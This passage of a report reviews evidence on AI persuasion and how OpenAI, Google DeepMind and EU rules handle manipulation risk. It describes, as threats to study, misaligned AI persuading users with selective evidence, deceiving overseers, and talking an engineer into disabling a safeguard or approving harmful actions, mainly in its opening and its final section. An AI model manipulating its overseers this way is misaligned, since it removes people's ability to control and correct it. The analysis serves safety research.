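When the target is a single decision-maker, such as an official who can approve a contract or an engineer who controls access to a computer system, the risk depends on the chance of persuading that person over however many attempts the persuader gets, not on how many other people the persuader can reach. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one can make the target more suspicious, as happened to Claude in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

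An AI system that someone relies on every day might persuade them without making an obvious attempt. The online post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers systems whose goals differ from those of their users. Such a system could influence both how a person reasons and what information they see. It could persuade them without lying, by highlighting some evidence and leaving out the rest. Asking a second AI to argue the other side might not help, because the second AI may be unable to catch the first one's lies. The post acknowledges that it does not strongly justify its claim about selective evidence.

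Average effects on survey participants are weak evidence about this case. Most of the experiments involved a single conversation on a chosen subject, with a chatbot participants had no reason to depend on. The e-book experiments, in which shoppers let a promotional chatbot guide them through the options, may be the closest comparison, but the shoppers had much less reason to check its advice than an official approving a contract would.

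## What the results mean for forecasts and safety policies

The best-known warnings about persuasive AI came before the large experiments. By late 2026, the evidence supported some of them, contradicted others and left the predictions about control of public opinion unproven.

### Three forecasts from 2023

On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, which might lead to "very strange outcomes" (reproduced in University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He gave no date and defined neither term, and Fox News (2023) noted that he did not elaborate on the outcomes.

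If "superhuman" means better than the best people at a task, the first half of Altman's forecast came true for text conversations between strangers, where AI beat champion debaters by mid-2026. But two months after his post, OpenAI published a much stricter standard. It described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest as "a superhuman persuasive threat". No experiment has shown anything close to that. The AI that beat the champions moved average opinion by about 13 points on a 0–100 scale. Whether superhuman persuasion arrived "well before" superhuman general intelligence is harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for the latter.

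Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, made more specific predictions, most of which the experiments can check.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one | Confirmed. Choosing among at least 12 drafts added 2.3 points to two open models' effect on a 0–100 scale |
| Personalized persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier" | Not so far. Personal data added 0.43 points |
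| People may distrust AI, which would make it less persuasive | Mixed. People argued back less when they knew they were talking to an AI, but more when someone warned them that it was biased |
| People may be persuaded even if they know they are talking to an AI | Confirmed. Labeling a chatbot as an AI made no difference |
| AI could shift mass opinion within a short time | Not shown. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a policy by about 1 percentage point |

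Burtell and Woodside also warned that if AI systems became more persuasive than 99% of humans, their unregulated spread could seriously degrade discussion between people. AI plausibly meets that condition now for text, since no individual in the experiments with experts clearly matched it. It is unknown whether discussion has degraded as a result, and because Burtell and Woodside wrote only that it "could", years without visible damage would not refute their warning.

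The third forecast is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, January 2024) reports that about 79% of them thought the manipulation of large-scale public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. That answer is too vague to score, because a researcher who gives a disaster a 5% chance may be extremely concerned about it, and because it doesn't specify how many opinions would have to change.

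Altman later shifted his emphasis, saying in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. An update may have accidentally made GPT-4o more persuasive, but models that nobody had steered had no detectable effect on policy views in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment.

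### Why model size was a poor guide

Forecasts based on model size did not account for the gains from conversation, instructions and post-training, which helped the best chatbots exceed the limit of about 12 points that researchers had expected for single messages. Size is an even less reliable basis for forecasts because much of the recent progress in language models has come from better methods rather than larger models.

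Some safety rules nevertheless depend on size. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

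about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Yet a Llama model of this size matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the help of a reward model, itself built on GPT-4o.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company decides whether an updated model needs a new full assessment based partly on the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. An update that made a chatbot more persuasive without improving those scores might not trigger a full assessment, although the company may also run lighter versions of its risk tests.

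### OpenAI's persuasion category

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), persuasion was one of four categories of catastrophic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its risk in every category was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It defined the levels for persuasion by comparison with people:

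- **Low:** as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** as persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".
- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

The scale took cost into account because, OpenAI reasoned, strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce everything up to its own level for almost nothing. The gap between medium and high is wide. Champion debaters and professional canvassers fall somewhere inside it, and no experiment can assign participants to be persuaded by a country-wide change agent, the benchmark for high. The 2026 results put AI above the human benchmark for medium but did not show whether it had reached high, and OpenAI itself called its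 thresholds speculative.

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as barely medium risk for persuasion. According to the model's safety report, called a system card, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but did better in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI also rated o1 as medium risk, and this rating did not block the release of either model.

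OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two reasons: many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. The company now tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure it, if the harm was not achievable with the tools of 2021, and if the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It now handles persuasion through other policies, including investigations of misuse and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

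It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. The definition of severe harm is the most obvious obstacle, because a manipulated election may not kill anyone or cause a measurable financial loss. Persuasion also looks less urgent than a biological weapon because most of its effects fade, though an election result stands even if voters later return to their old views. The other criteria offer weaker grounds for removal. Researchers can measure opinion change well, even if they can't say how many points would be catastrophic. Expert-level persuasion for a few cents per conversation is also new, since nobody could buy it in 2021.

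OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework rested mainly on a definition of harm, not on evidence that AI was unpersuasive. The largest experiments came out later. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, while Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, wrote that dropping it seemed right.

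Legal requirements led OpenAI to address manipulation again in 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI defined risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, and called its approach "exploratory". It argued that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The company still regards the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

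Monitoring can reveal who is using a model to run a covert campaign, which no survey experiment can predict. It does not measure how many people the campaign persuaded, and it cannot cover models that people run on their own computers. It is also not a reason to skip testing. Academic researchers have repeatedly measured how persuasive commercial models are, and OpenAI could do the same before releasing a model.

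### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category, Google DeepMind announced that it was adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result.

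The April 2026 version keeps this threshold but marks it as exploratory. It also introduces lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The experiments partly support this reasoning, since warnings shown just before a conversation cut opinion change by up to about half.

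This policy has a more direct experimental basis than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind (2026) says its manipulation tests for models including Gemini 3 Pro are based on the methods from its study of 10,101 people, which recorded petition signatures and money staked as well as opinions. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation that includes testing by outside organisations.

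Google DeepMind has not defined "substantially" in terms of a number of points, a share of people or a length of time. It is therefore unclear whether a model would qualify if it moved opinion by 13 points for a day, or by 2 points for a year.

### European law and the international report

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. OpenAI tells its customers that the prohibited practices carry an unacceptable level of risk.

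The ban rests on a principle about people's freedom to decide, so the effect sizes in these experiments can't show whether it is justified. But the experiments do show that much of AI persuasion probably falls outside it. A chatbot that openly wins someone over with accurate facts is not manipulating them in the ban's sense, however large its effect. Covert remarks like those in Velez and colleagues' experiment are more likely to count, because users don't know about the hidden instruction. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which would be hard with an average shift of about 1 percentage point.

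Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. In April, Fortune had reported that members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft weakened the testing requirements. The final code mentions persuasion over several turns of conversation, influence that people cannot detect, and personalized targeting. The experiments strongly support attention to conversation but give less reason to single out targeting, at least with the kinds of personal data tested so far.

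The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts backed by over 30 countries, informs governments but does not set rules. Published in February 2026, it concluded that AI-generated content could change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that its documented use for manipulation was not yet widespread. The first conclusion is already too cautious because it predates the experiments with champion debaters, which came out four months later. Those experiments don't affect the second conclusion, which is about use.

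### What a better evaluation would measure

A developer could base most of a good evaluation on the existing experiments. It would compare a new model with the previous one and with a control group, on many issues. It would also survey the same people again and give them the chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition or donating, because effects on attitudes poorly predicted effects on action.

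Measuring these outcomes takes different numbers of people. The calculations assume that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting each difference in the table, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between people's first and later answers.

| Difference between two models | People needed per model |
|---|---|
| 3 points of opinion on a 0–100 scale, directly afterwards | About 390 |
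| 1.2 points a month later, if 40% of the difference remains | About 2,450, or 3,500 if 30% do not return |
| 4 percentage points in signatures, if about 30% sign | About 2,060 |

Recruiting 3,500 people per model would cover all three. At roughly £4 per person for a 20-minute session, the two groups would cost £28,000, excluding fees, the control group and the follow-up survey. That is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. The correlation would probably be lower after a month, so somewhat more people would be needed.

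The developer should also test a version of the model trained to persuade, because a determined user may build one. If anyone can download the model, that version is more relevant than the original. OpenAI promised in 2023 to run its evaluations on versions fine-tuned for misuse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained in 2025 that its new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

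Exposure is the only quantity that a paid survey can't measure. Developers can estimate it from their records of how often people discuss elections, health or money with a chatbot, and can publish each topic's share of conversations, as Anthropic has done for politics. Measuring covert influence requires a field experiment like Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, which is slower and more expensive but doesn't have to be repeated for every model.

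### Risks outside the experiments

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade the people responsible for controlling it. Burtell and Woodside describe a real case that comes close. In 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, and went public after Google put him on leave. Google had not intended LaMDA to persuade anyone of this.

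Neither a single anecdote nor average opinion shifts among survey participants can show how often an AI would persuade an overseer to approve a harmful action. An overseer may work with the same system for months and approve many requests a day, and one bad approval may be enough to cause harm. A useful experiment would give professional reviewers the power to block harmful actions, have an AI argue for some of them, and compare how often reviewers approve those requests with how often they approve identical requests submitted without an argument.

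OpenAI's 2025 framework still covers parts of this problem under other names. It lists both "undermining safeguards", which includes deceiving overseers, and long-range autonomy, which includes tricking people into giving access, as areas for further research. OpenAI has not set release thresholds for either. Its reasons for dropping persuasion apply better to campaigns aimed at the public than to an AI that talks one engineer into disabling a safeguard.

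Emotional dependence is another gap. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft created in China, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its developers designed it to prolong conversations, which averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text chats between people. Users of a similar product, Replika, soon shared intimate details, and one described the chatbot as a "wife kind of thing". Burtell and Woodside imagine such a companion recommending a restaurant that has paid for the mention, or casting doubt on a candidate after a televised debate.

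The closest experiment, Google DeepMind's five days of conversations about relationships, was far too short to create that kind of attachment. Researchers could not ethically make people dependent on a chatbot to study the effects, but they could work with people who already use a companion chatbot and randomize whether it recommends something harmless, such as one of two charities.

The experiments also didn't test the effect of many AI accounts posing as a crowd. Burtell and Woodside worry about this because people tend to conform to the views around them and often misjudge how common those views are. The British experiments included chatbots that stressed what other people think, but each participant was talking to one chatbot that described public opinion, not reading hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to members of the public.
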